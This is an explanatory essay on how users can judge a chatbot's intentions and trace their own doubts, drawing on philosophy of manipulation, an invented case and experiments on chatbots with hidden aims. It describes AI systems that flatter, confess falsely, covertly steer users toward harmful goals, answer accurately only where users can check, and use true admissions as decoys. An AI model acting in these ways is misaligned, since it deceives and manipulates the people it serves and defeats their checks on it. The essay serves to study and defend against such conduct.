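Even unusual behaviour would not be good evidence that an AI has feelings. Andrews and Birch imagine a model that is asked for a soldering iron advertisement and instead pleads with the user to recognise its misery. This would disturb a user, but the training data already includes discussions of how an AI might convince people of its feelings, and would soon include their essay too. Physical signs have the same weakness. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The grimace is no evidence of pain, because the robot only registers the pressure and displays a typical human expression. Octopuses, by contrast, have not learned from human data which behaviour people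 find convincing, so mimicry of humans is not a serious explanation when such an animal shows many different signs of feeling.

The essay concerns sentience, the capacity to feel, but its reasoning also applies to signs of good or bad intentions. Human writing is full of frank confessions, kindly experts and gloating villains, and a model could produce any of them whether it had bad intentions or none at all. So neither ChatGPT's confession to Torres nor its announced reform was good evidence of its intentions. Users who are wary of a sinister tone should be just as careful not to take a warm one as a sign of good faith.

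Signs of sincerity are better evidence in people than in a chatbot because they depend more closely on the state behind them. This is so even though people learn from each other how to sound sincere, and confidence tricksters learn it very well. On Fred Dretske's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sally can see that Tom is angry only if he would not look angry to her unless he was. Tom's wife may be able to meet this condition because she knows him well. A chatbot will write in an angry voice whenever a user asks for one, for a story or a joke, so its angry voice doesn't depend on anger in the way that Tom's scowl does. This also applies to a user who has talked to a chatbot every day for months, though she may feel that she knows it as well as Tom's wife knows him.

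### Aims without a mind

Aims are easier to investigate than feelings because they affect results. A user can expect a chess program to take an undefended queen even if it cares nothing about winning. If it only imitated trying to win but still beat her every time, the difference wouldn't matter to her. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor argued that people can be justified in ascribing mental states by the "simplicity, plausibility and predictive adequacy" of the whole explanation. Similarly, a user has reason to credit a system with an aim if doing so predicts its behaviour across a range of situations better than the alternatives do.

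A system can have an aim in this sense without having a mind. Andrews and Birch describe a system whose objective is to maximise user-satisfaction scores. It learns that people who believe their chatbot is sentient tend to be more satisfied, so persuading them that it is sentient serves the objective, even though it feels nothing.

It is harder to work out which aim a system has. Suppose developers rewarded a chatbot for agreeing with people. It may have acquired a simple habit of agreeing, or it may pursue approval by whatever means work. In most conversations, both would produce the same flattery. But with a user who plainly enjoys an argument, a system that pursues approval would contradict her even when she was right, while one with the simple habit would still agree. Researchers can set up thousands of such situations and compare the results, but a user with a single conversation has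 little chance of telling the two apart.

The aim behind an output can also belong to people. If a company instructs its chatbot to favour certain products, the user can investigate that aim as they would any other human intention. Most of the evidence is outside the chat, such as how the company makes its money, what its former employees report and what its internal documents contain.

Influence requires neither a mind nor an aim. A road sign that the wind has turned round will send drivers the wrong way.

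### Rival accounts of manipulation

Whether a chatbot can manipulate a user without intending to depends partly on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers disagree about. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most of their definitions into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

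For example, a user tells a chatbot that she thinks it has been keeping things from her. It replies that she is right, and perceptive to have noticed. It agrees because its training rewarded agreement, not because anyone told it to or because it has a plan.

One account defines manipulation as influence that **bypasses reason**. Taken literally, this means influence that never enters a person's deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising to work. The chatbot's reply doesn't fit this definition, since the user reads it and treats it as a reason. Noggle notes that the literal version also excludes most everyday manipulation, including guilt trips. A looser version counts any non-rational influence, but that would make it manipulative to dress up for a job interview. Other philosophers focus on whether the influence responds to reasons. Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence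 that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Except for "deliberately", this describes the chatbot well, since it would have endorsed the suspicion whether or not it was justified. Influence can bypass reason without being intended to, but Gorin and several others add intention as a requirement.

Shakespeare's Iago is the standard example of manipulation by trickery. He gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions while posing as his friend. In a 1996 paper, Noggle defined manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery view the most influential account but rejects it. The user who becomes surer of her suspicion without any new evidence has been led into the kind of mistake Othello makes. But Noggle's definition requires an attempt, and Claudia Mills's version requires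 the manipulator to know that the reasons offered are bad. The chatbot in the example meets neither condition. Anne Barnhill's broader definition requires only that someone directly influence a person so that she falls short of these norms, in a way that is typically or probably against her interests. The chatbot could count as a manipulator under this definition if a "someone" can be a machine.

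The pressure account places manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. A doctor applies such pressure when he makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and a child does so by nagging for a new phone. The chatbot puts no pressure on the user by agreeing with her, so its reply isn't manipulation in this sense. Pleading with her to stay whenever she tried to leave would be closer to manipulation. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver require the pressure to be "deliberate and calculated". Most defenders of the account claim only that some manipulation is pressure, so it can't settle whether cases without pressure are manipulation.

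**Hidden influence.** Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulating people as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Much of this fits the example. The user probably doesn't know that training rewarded agreement, and liking to be told one is right is a vulnerability that agreement can exploit. But the definition requires intention, so it doesn't apply unless there is a person behind the reply.

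Noggle objects to accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence, because nagging and peer pressure are visible. Susser and colleagues reply that in such cases someone has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed, and that an influence a person knows about becomes one more thing she can take into account. On this view, a user who correctly identifies how the system is influencing her has largely escaped the manipulation, because the influence is no longer hidden. But if someone planted her suspicion, she may be on guard against an imaginary trick while the real one stays hidden.

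### Manipulation without intention

Even between people, manipulation can involve little intention. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only want someone to do something and be reckless about how to bring it about. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her and so makes them feel guilty, apparently without consciously intending to. Both accounts weaken the requirement of intention, but Baron's manipulator still wants something, and Joan is still a person with motives.

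Machines are a harder case because they may have no motives at all. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that systems can learn manipulative behaviour that their designers did not intend, for instance by learning to imitate people. Noggle gives the example of an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever hold people's attention. It could easily settle on tricks that everyone would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen them.

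If manipulation requires intention and an algorithm has none, a flattering message is manipulation when a swindler sends it but not when a chatbot does, even though it affects the reader in the same way. Dropping the requirement altogether, however, would make the definition too broad. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives the example of Daniel, in whom another person's influence triggers a sudden, overwhelming desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning, yet the person hasn't manipulated him.

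The idea of a function offers a way between these positions. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* argues that an online influence can be non-accidental without being intentional, because it has the function of affecting people. A heart has the function of pumping blood, though nobody intended it to. The agreeable chatbot's flattery is non-accidental because training rewarded it. If the person who affected Daniel did so by chance, that influence had no such function. The function of the chatbot's reply was to win approval, so the user's growing suspicion is a side effect and doesn't show that the system's function was to make people suspicious.

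Michael Klenk's account seems to fit the example best. As Noggle summarises it, a manipulator influences someone while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to her. A chatbot can't be negligent in quite the way a person can, but its training may have rewarded agreement whether or not the user had good reasons for her view, and its replies can reflect that. Alternatively, the fault could lie with the developers. If they took too little care to prevent manipulative replies, the system manipulates people even though nobody designed it to. Whether the chatbot in the example manipulates its user would then depend on what its developers did, which she can't discover from the reply.

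A broad working definition of manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness in judgement instead of giving reasons, whether or not anyone intended it. Philosophers who think manipulation requires intention will find this too broad, and intention does matter a great deal for blame, as when a company sets out to deceive its customers. But the user in the example has to decide how much weight to give to "you are right". If the system would have said it whatever the facts were, the reply deserves no weight, even if it doesn't count as manipulation.

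### Whether to settle intention before acting

A user has good reason to try to find out what a system is aiming at, because its aims help predict what it will do next. A merely careless system will make mistakes in all sorts of places. A sycophantic one will make them where the user has revealed an opinion, so she can partly protect herself by not revealing her opinions. A system that is trying to deceive her will be accurate where she is likely to check and misleading where she isn't, so hiding her opinions won't be enough to protect her.

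This also affects how much she can learn from a test. Suppose she checks 50 answers and finds them all correct. A system that made random errors in 5% of its answers would pass this test only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077), so the result is good evidence against an error rate that high. But a system that could tell which answers she was able to check, and misled her only on the others, would pass every time, so she would learn nothing from the test about the answers she can't check, where she most needs to rely on the system.

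The argument against waiting to learn the system's intentions is that a user can often test an answer without knowing them. If a chatbot tells her the wrong dose of a drug, a pharmacist can correct it whether the cause was malice, sycophancy or a misprint in the training data. Similarly, Dretske and other philosophers sometimes called externalists hold that Sally can know that Tom is angry without first refuting the sceptic who asks whether Tom has a mind.

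Intention may also be impossible to establish. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) discusses reports that ChatGPT, in a conversation about sushi, had steered users towards buying a nutrition programme and given a working link. OpenAI had announced that it was experimenting with product details and purchase links in ChatGPT. One of its engineers attributed the recommendations to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, but *Beyond Accuracy* suggests that a commercial intention might be difficult to rule out. A user might never be able to settle that dispute, but she could still decide whether to buy the programme by asking whether she needed it and whether it was any good.

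The sushi case also shows that checking individual facts is not enough. Li and colleagues point out that an answer with no factual errors can still steer people through its tone, its emphasis and what it leaves out. An answer may give a product's correct name, price and link but never mention a cheaper alternative. A user can look for such omissions without knowing whether anyone intended them, for example by asking what a knowledgeable friend would have added.

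On balance, a user doesn't have to determine the system's intentions before she acts. If she can check the answer she needs, the intention behind it makes little difference. She does need to consider intentions when she decides how far the answers she has checked justify trusting those she hasn't. A deceptive system might have passed all her earlier tests, so when she can't check an answer and a mistake would be serious, she has good reason to get it from somebody else.

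## Judging a doubt by where it came from

Even when a user can't discover what a system intended, she can often discover how her doubt about it began. Most chat services keep a record of past conversations, so she can look up who wrote what, and in what order. Tracing a doubt takes five steps:

1. Write the doubt down as a single claim that could turn out to be false.
2. Find the point at which the claim first appeared.
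3. See who voiced it first.
4. List whatever supports it apart from the system's own words.
5. Ask whether the doubt would have arisen if the system had been reliable.

In this invented example, Ruth is writing a note for her town council supporting a lower speed limit near a school. At 10:05 she asks a chatbot for research on lower limits. It gives her four references but warns that it could not confirm one of them, a 2014 article, and that she should look it up. At 10:40 she checks the journal's online index and finds that the journal exists but never published the article. At 10:45 she tells the chatbot this and asks whether it has just been telling her what she wants to hear. It apologises and says that she has seen through it, and that it guessed which side she was on and hid the studies against lower limits from her. When she asks what else it has done, it writes three paragraphs about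 its strategy. By lunchtime she has told a colleague that the chatbot is crooked.

"The chatbot is crooked" is too vague to trace. Ruth has at least two more specific beliefs, that the chatbot makes up references and that it hid studies from her. She should trace them separately because she came to them in quite different ways.

The chatbot first made the claim about made-up references in its 10:05 warning, before Ruth had thought of it. The journal's index supports the claim independently of the chat. A chatbot that was more reliable about references would probably have given her four real ones, and she would have found the 2014 article where it was supposed to be. Her doubt therefore depends on how reliable the chatbot is, which makes it genuine scepticism even though the chatbot raised it first.

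The claim about hidden studies first appeared at 10:45. Ruth hinted at it by asking about flattery, but the chatbot introduced the ideas of hiding and strategy. Apart from the chatbot's words, her only evidence is that all four references favoured lower limits, which is weak because she doesn't know how much research points the other way. A chatbot that tends to agree with users' accusations could have written the same confession even if it had chosen its references fairly. So her doubt is induced suspicion, at least until she finds better evidence, though the claim could still be true.

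In the fifth step, Ruth uses what she gathered in the other four to tell genuine scepticism from induced suspicion. This step is the hardest because she can only estimate how a conversation that never took place would have gone. Some doubts also have no clear beginning. Someone who has grown uneasy over several months might look for the first time she checked an answer and see what came just before it. She may also find that the doubt came from a friend or a newspaper, rather than from her or the system.

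### Remembering who said it first

Ruth can do all this on the same day with the conversation open. If she relied on her memory a week later, she might well get the third step wrong. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people each come up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and had to say whether they had produced each idea and each sentence alone or with the chatbot.

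When participants had done everything themselves, they correctly identified the source of the idea 92.4% of the time. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they were right only 37.7% of the time. They had two answers to choose from, so this was worse than chance, and every mistake meant claiming the chatbot's idea as their own. They also made the opposite mistake: when they had thought of the idea and the chatbot had written the sentence, they gave the chatbot some of the credit for the idea about a third of the time.

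Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. For chatbot ideas they had written up themselves, participants rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100, and they were less than one point more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. They also falsely remembered working on about four in ten new sentences about a familiar problem. A user might similarly recall voicing a suspicion that appears nowhere in the conversation.

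Ruth's suspicion about the hidden studies resembles the case that participants remembered worst. The chatbot supplied most of the idea, and she then put it into her own words for a colleague. A week later she may sincerely believe she worked it out herself. The comparison is loose, because Zindulka and colleagues tested suggestions about practical problems, and people might remember an upsetting accusation better than a proposal about plastic waste. But Ruth can easily reread the conversation, and the experiment gives her no reason to trust her memory instead.

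### Doubt that begins with a surprise

The procedure is useful only if a doubt's origin affects its worth. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who founded pragmatism, thought the origin mattered a great deal. In *The Fixation of Belief*, he described doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and belief as a calm one that guides what they do. He called the struggle "inquiry" and held that it takes "a real and living doubt" to start it, not just a question written on paper. In *What Pragmatism Is* (1905), he made fun of philosophers who propose to begin by doubting everything, as if doubting were as easy as lying. He wrote there that a belief is a habit of mind that continues undisturbed until some surprise begins to break it up.

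In a companion article, which Hildebrand quotes in *Genuine Doubt and the Community in Peirce's Theory of Inquiry*, Peirce wrote that genuine doubt "always has an external origin, usually from surprise". He thought nobody could create a genuine doubt by an act of will, any more than they could genuinely surprise themselves.

Ruth's experience with the journal's index fits this description, because she expected to find an article and it wasn't there. The regress of doubt doesn't fit it well, since a user can write "perhaps this doubt was planted too" as many times as she likes without anything having surprised her.

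Peirce's "genuine doubt" is a doubt that a person really has, one that disturbs a habit, whereas genuine scepticism has to depend on how reliable the system is. The confession at 10:45 surprised Ruth as much as the missing article did, and it came from outside her. Torres was presumably surprised to read "You were supposed to break." If an external surprise were enough to make scepticism genuine, the suspicions that followed would be as legitimate as any others.

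Hildebrand also quotes a stricter test from Peirce, who says that to settle their doubts, people need a method that lets "something upon which our thinking has no effect" determine their beliefs. The journal's index passes this test because it lists the same articles whatever Ruth thinks of the chatbot, but the chatbot's reply fails because the model generated it from a conversation that included her accusation. For a chatbot user, then, whether the source of the surprise would have stayed the same if she had typed something else matters more than whether it was outside her head.

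Hildebrand points out that Peirce was inconsistent on this. Elsewhere Peirce allowed that the experience that breaks a belief may be internal, and in later work he described a kind of philosophical inquiry that begins when someone deliberately examines her beliefs, with real doubt arriving only partway through. By that later standard, a user may reasonably check a chatbot's references routinely, without first suspecting anything. Hildebrand worries about going further and letting people create doubts at will. They might do it to support a pet theory, and manufactured doubts could come to rival those that experience forces on them, so that inquirers would no longer converge on the same answers. He was thinking of people who manufacture their own doubts, but a chatbot that agrees with every suspicion makes it much easier to do so by accident.

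The absence of doubt is poor evidence too. Poggiani's *Critical Reflection and Common-Sense Beliefs* stresses that Peirce did not treat being unable to doubt something as a sign that it was true. One of Peirce's examples is the principle that a whole is greater than any of its parts. It seems undeniable until somebody points out that every whole number has a double, and that all the doubles are even, so there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Anyone can verify this after hearing it once, whether from a mathematician or a chatbot. A user who has never doubted a fluent chatbot may not have come across the remark that would make her doubt it.

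### Beliefs with irrelevant causes

More recent philosophers have discussed the origins of belief under the heading of irrelevant influences. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true because of what they mean from those that depend on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

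Explaining why someone believes something doesn't always discredit the belief. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) begins with a man who believes that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as one that has affected a person's belief but doesn't bear on whether it is true. Only one of Ruth's two beliefs was affected by such an influence. The missing article bears directly on whether the chatbot makes up references. But the chatbot's readiness to agree with her, which helped to produce her belief about the hidden studies, has no bearing on whether there were any.

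One response is that irrelevant influences on a belief give no reason to doubt it. Ronald Dworkin held that someone with good grounds for a belief can consider himself lucky that his upbringing led him to it. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence that they had gone wrong. If someone learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, she should doubt that belief, even though she has learned nothing new about Maine.

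But everyone's beliefs have irrelevant causes, and it would be absurd to give them all up. To separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones, Vavova imagines an experiment. Volunteers watch a short video and then read data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. One volunteer finds the evidence for it overwhelming and buys her grandmother a dog. She then learns by email that half of the videos contained hidden cues that made people misread the data in favour of pet therapy. The researchers won't tell her which video she saw. She can't reasonably conclude that she saw the harmless one because pet therapy works and she believes it does. The experimenter knows that hidden cues could have affected her own beliefs too, as almost anything could have, but the volunteer has learned that there is a 50% chance they affected hers.

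Vavova draws from this the principle that a person must revise her confidence in a belief, as far as she can, to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. "Independent" means that she must set aside the belief, and the arguments and evidence for it, when she judges how likely she is to be wrong.

Ruth can apply this to the hidden studies by setting aside the confession and asking what else she knows about how chatbots respond to accusations. She knows that they tend to agree with users and invent stories about themselves, and neither fact depends on whether this chatbot hid anything from her. This gives her an independent reason to think such a confession could mislead her, so she should be less confident that it is true.

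Vavova reports that White suspected worries about irrelevant influences were mostly worries about disagreement. On that view, Cohen should be troubled that equally able people at Harvard thought differently, or would have if they had existed. Similarly, Ruth might have praised the chatbot for its balanced selection, and it would probably have thanked her and agreed. She would then believe the opposite of what she believes now, on the strength of the same four references. Vavova thinks the real worry is that Cohen may not have formed his belief reliably, and that disagreement is only one of the things that can alert him to this. On either account, Ruth has the same reason to revise her belief.

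White's more fundamental worry was that if people always needed independent grounds for thinking themselves reliable, they would have to rule out every sceptical possibility and would end up knowing almost nothing. Vavova agrees that such a requirement would be too strong, and asks people to revise their beliefs only when they have positive reason to think they have gone wrong. This keeps the principle from leading to another regress of doubt, but also makes it rather lenient towards people who know little. Someone who has never heard of sycophancy has no particular reason to distrust a chatbot's confession, and the principle doesn't require her to look for one.

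### Keeping a doubt after learning its history

Ruth might also wonder whether her doubt is really her own. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman argues that a person is autonomous with respect to a value or character trait only if she would not feel deeply alienated from it on learning how it came about. He imagines a devoted revolutionary who discovers that her devotion is entirely the result of a kidnapping and torture she had forgotten. If she would then disavow her devotion, it was never fully hers. Someone who thinks her parents were too strict can still pass Christman's test if she is content with the person she became, because only her attitude to the result matters.

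*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes an earlier version of the test, which depends on whether the person resisted the development of a desire, or would have resisted it if she had paid attention. Both versions are easy to apply to doubts. Ruth would probably be glad to keep her doubt about the references, even knowing that the chatbot prompted it. She would be less willing to keep her belief in the hidden studies once she saw that it rested on a reply to her own leading question.

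Whatever planted the attitude might also influence how the person thinks about its history. Christman therefore requires that the person reflect without distorting factors that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs that prevent settled concentration. Torres knew that ChatGPT had misled him, and he still embraced the mission it gave him next. He had been taking more ketamine, and he was going over the history of his beliefs with ChatGPT itself. A sycophantic chatbot doesn't guarantee a particular result, but it pushes users further in the direction they already lean. Ruth would do better to go over the record away from the chat, perhaps with the colleague she told at lunch.

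Even when a person reflects under good conditions, the test shows only whether a doubt is her own, and people can wholeheartedly endorse false suspicions. Christman offers it as a test of autonomy, not of evidence. It is most useful to someone who feels that a system has manipulated her and wants to know how to respond to that feeling. She may still have good reason to keep a doubt even if she resents how she acquired it.

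What started a doubt may also differ from what now keeps it going. *Beyond History* takes up Mele's argument that full autonomy depends on how a person acquired an attitude, how she continues to hold it and how it affects her behaviour. A doubt that began with a false reference can last for weeks because a chatbot keeps agreeing with it. But if Ruth searched the literature herself and found a dozen well-known studies against lower limits, her suspicion of one-sidedness would be properly supported, and it would hardly matter that a dubious confession had started it.

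### When the system raises the doubt honestly

The table below separates who raised a doubt from whether the doubt depends on the system's reliability. Users may be tempted to consider only who raised it, trusting the doubts they thought of themselves and discarding those the system suggested.

| | The doubt depends on how reliable the system is | The doubt would arise either way |
|---|---|---|
| **The user raised it** | A user looks up an article unprompted and can't find it: genuine scepticism | A user remarks that the chatbot seems shifty, and it agrees, as it would with any such remark: induced suspicion |
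| **The system raised it** | The chatbot flags the one reference it could not confirm: genuine scepticism | The chatbot volunteers a story about its secret strategy: induced suspicion |

Some doubts about an AI system are not caused by the system. If a person distrusts all machines, and would distrust this one however it behaved, their doubt is a prejudice rather than genuine scepticism or induced suspicion.

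The lower-left case, genuine scepticism caused by the system, is the easiest to overlook. A warning from the system can justify doubt if the system gives it more often when something is wrong than when nothing is. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot supplies 1,000 references, of which 50 are false, and flags 40 of the false ones and 95 of the 950 real ones. A flagged reference then has about a 30% chance of being false (40 out of 135), while an unflagged one has about a 1% chance (10 out of 865). A user who lets the system choose which references she doubts, and checks only those, will catch 40 of the 50 false ones with 135 searches instead of 1,000.

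Many chatbots also display a general notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is true, but it appears beside both good and bad answers, so it can't help a user decide which to doubt. If a chatbot put the same warning on every reference, 5% of the flagged references would be false, the same share as in the whole set.

A user therefore needs to know how a system's warnings have compared with the facts. Ruth has only one comparison so far. The chatbot flagged the 2014 article, which turned out not to exist, and this is weak evidence that its warnings are reliable. If she looks up the other three references and finds them all, she will have slightly more reason to rely on its warnings next time, while remaining wary of its references.

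### How much a doubt should count if someone may have planted it

Vavova's principle doesn't specify how far a person should revise, since that depends on the details. Where the details are simple enough, the person can work it out using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the system is untrustworthy divided by its probability if the system is trustworthy.

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that 10% of chatbots are "untrustworthy", meaning that they invent references too often for Ruth to rely on them for references. In one morning, an untrustworthy chatbot gives her a false citation with probability 0.6 and a trustworthy one with probability 0.1, so the likelihood ratio of a false citation is 0.6 / 0.1, or 6. Among 100 chatbots, 6 of the 10 untrustworthy ones and 9 of the 90 trustworthy ones would give her a false citation. So when she finds one,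 the probability that her chatbot is untrustworthy rises from 10% to 6 out of 15, or 40%.

Now suppose that Ruth has lost the conversation and remembers only that she came away doubting the references. There is a chance q that the chatbot would have talked her into this doubt whatever its references were like, for instance by agreeing with a passing remark. Otherwise she comes to doubt the references only if she finds a false one. Having the doubt then has a likelihood ratio of

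(q + 0.6(1 − q)) / (q + 0.1(1 − q))

The numerator adds the chance that the doubt was planted to the chance that it wasn't planted and an untrustworthy chatbot produced a false citation. The denominator does the same for a trustworthy chatbot. At q = 0.2 the ratio is 0.68 / 0.28, or about 2.4, which raises the probability that the chatbot is untrustworthy from 10% to 21%.

The result is different if only untrustworthy chatbots plant doubts. That could happen if the same careless training led a chatbot both to invent references and to agree with every accusation. The denominator of the ratio is then 0.1, so at q = 0.2 the ratio is 6.8. The next table gives the probability that the chatbot is untrustworthy, given that Ruth has the doubt, for several values of q.

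| Chance q of a planted doubt | All chatbots plant doubts equally often | Only untrustworthy chatbots plant doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 47% |
| 1 | 10% | 53% |

In the middle column, the chance that the doubt was planted weakens it, but the doubt becomes worthless only when q reaches 1. For any smaller q, the top line of the formula exceeds the bottom line by 0.5(1 − q). The regress of doubt would hold only if every chatbot were certain to plant the doubt, whether its references were good or bad.

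A doubt can be evidence even if it was probably planted. At q = 0.2, Ruth would get a planted doubt on 200 mornings out of 1,000. On the other 800, she would find a false citation about 15% of the time, which adds 120 doubts. So 200 of her 320 doubts, or 62.5%, would have arisen whatever the references were like. Her chatbot is still about twice as likely to be untrustworthy when she has the doubt as it was before.

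She can get a much better estimate than 21% by tracing the doubt to its source and looking up the references. On 150 of the 320 mornings, she would find that the chatbot had given her a false citation, and the probability that it was untrustworthy would be 40%. On the other 170, all the references would be real, and the probability would fall to about 5%.

In the right-hand column, the possibility of planting makes the doubt stronger evidence that the chatbot is untrustworthy. If only untrustworthy chatbots plant doubts, a planted doubt proves it. Trustworthy chatbots might instead be the ones that plant doubts, by being so ready to admit fault that they apologise for sound references. If they did this 70% of the time and untrustworthy chatbots never did, the doubt would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.8 and would slightly lower the probability that the chatbot was untrustworthy, to around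 8%.

Nobody knows q for any real chatbot, and it probably varies a lot with what the user types. The calculation is still useful because it shows that if Ruth thinks a system can plant doubts, she needs to find out whether reliable systems do it as often as unreliable ones.

### Planted doubts that are true, and decoys

Planting a doubt doesn't change the facts it is about. If a chatbot talks all its users into doubting its references, those doubts will be correct whenever the references are bad. In the bottom row of the middle column, where every doubt is planted, 10% of the doubts are still true. When Ruth discovers that a doubt of this kind was planted, she should return to her earlier estimate of 10%. If she decided instead that the chatbot must be trustworthy, she would be committing the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from.

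A doubt, whether true or false, is a decoy when it draws a user's attention away from where the system is failing her. Suppose the chatbot also gave Ruth a wrong figure for how many injuries lower limits prevent. She spends the afternoon hunting for hidden studies and sends the council her note with the figure still in it. Nobody designed her suspicion as a decoy, but it worked as one because it was dramatic and took a long time to investigate, while the figure looked dull and would have taken five minutes to check.

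A true doubt can be an even better decoy, because checking it confirms it. If a chatbot correctly admits that it got a page number wrong, the user may conclude that it owns up to its mistakes and stop looking for others. Whether she is right depends on how often deceptive chatbots make the same kind of admission. Suppose, for illustration, that honest and deceptive chatbots both volunteer a small, true fault in 30% of conversations, since doing so barely weakens a deception. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and she learns nothing about the chatbot's other answers by confirming the fault. If deceptive chatbots do it in 45% of conversations and honest ones still do it in 30%, the ratio is 1.5 in favour of deception, and the admission should make her slightly more suspicious. To earn much trust, an admission would have to be one that a deceptive chatbot could hardly make without undermining its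 deception, such as one that exposed its most damaging falsehood.

Nobody has shown that a chatbot has deliberately used a decoy on a real user, but Ruth can guard against accidental and deliberate decoys in the same way. Before she follows up a doubt, she can list the few answers her note to the council depends on most and check those, whether or not the doubt concerns them.

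## How well users notice that they are being steered

Ruth began to doubt her chatbot because a journal's index contradicted it, but many people never suspect a chatbot that is steering them. To measure how common this is, researchers in several recent experiments gave a chatbot a hidden aim, let volunteers talk to it, and recorded how much it influenced them and what they noticed.

### An experiment that labelled the manipulation

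Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Each person rated how true eight statements seemed, from 0 to 100, and how confident they felt. They then chose a topic on which both ratings were low. The chatbot, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had instructions to push them towards an aim related to that topic and never to reveal it. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After sending seven to ten messages, people rated the statement on their topic again.

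Of the participants, 250 saw an ordinary-looking chat window. The other 238 used an interface called DISARM, which interrupted them after the chatbot's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. A small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants who clicked on the reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might work on them and the hidden aim it might serve.

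People moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the labels and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. The standard deviation was more than 20 points in both groups, so the labels did not protect everybody, and some people resisted without them.

People's confidence in their ratings rose by 11.2 points without the labels and 10.7 with them, which is practically the same. It rose just as much among people the chatbot had steered as among those who had mostly resisted it. A user therefore can't tell whether a chatbot has steered her by asking herself how confident she now feels.

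The group without labels also rated the chatbot's intentions more favourably, averaging 5.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 in the labelled group. At the end, Smith and colleagues told everyone about the hidden aim and asked again whether they planned to act on any of the advice. Both groups became less willing, but the group without labels was still more willing (3.6) than the labelled group (2.8). Learning about the manipulation during the conversation seems to have left people less willing to follow the advice than learning about it afterwards.

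The labels worked even though few people confronted the chatbot. Of the 1,927 messages from the labelled group, 40.5% offered no resistance and 28.4% argued with the content of the advice. Only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives, and about 1% asked for sources or proof. People who went along with the chatbot more often tended to move further towards its aim, while challenging its motives was not reliably linked to which way people moved. These are only correlations, and people who are hard to persuade may argue more.

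The experiment showed that people can use an accurate warning, but not that they can tell it from a false one, because nobody talked to an honest chatbot. The labels were accurate, so the doubts they raised count as genuine scepticism. But false labels on good advice might have held people's beliefs in place just as firmly.

### Why tone is a poor guide

DISARM's labels were accurate because they came from the chatbot's own plan. Before each reply, the chatbot had to choose at most one tactic and one aim, and the interface displayed its choice. Ordinary users don't see such a plan, so they have to recognise tactics and aims from the text.

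Smith and colleagues tried working from the text too. Two of them independently labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies, and their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was only moderate, at 0.35 to 0.49. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree on half of the replies by chance, a kappa of 0.4 means that they agree on 70%. The researchers also gave the task to a language model, whose agreement with their labels was between 0.01 and 0.11. On the same assumption, a kappa of 0.05 means agreement on 52.5% of the replies, barely more than chance.

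Unlike a user in the middle of a conversation, the two annotators knew that the chatbot was manipulative, had a list of tactics to look for, and could reread each reply. However, they disagreed about which tactics and aims the replies contained, so their results don't show that people are unable to sense pressure at all. In pilot interviews, one person had felt that the chatbot "was trying to push me" without knowing how. An early version was so blunt that people recognised its intent unaided, and the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. A user who relies on tone will mostly catch crude manipulation, which often has a recognisable tone.

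Manipulative language is also a poor guide to how much a conversation has changed someone's beliefs. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, some a benign one and some none. The researchers scored the transcripts with four existing automatic methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion, which together gave nine scores. Eight of these had correlations of less than 0.05 with how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

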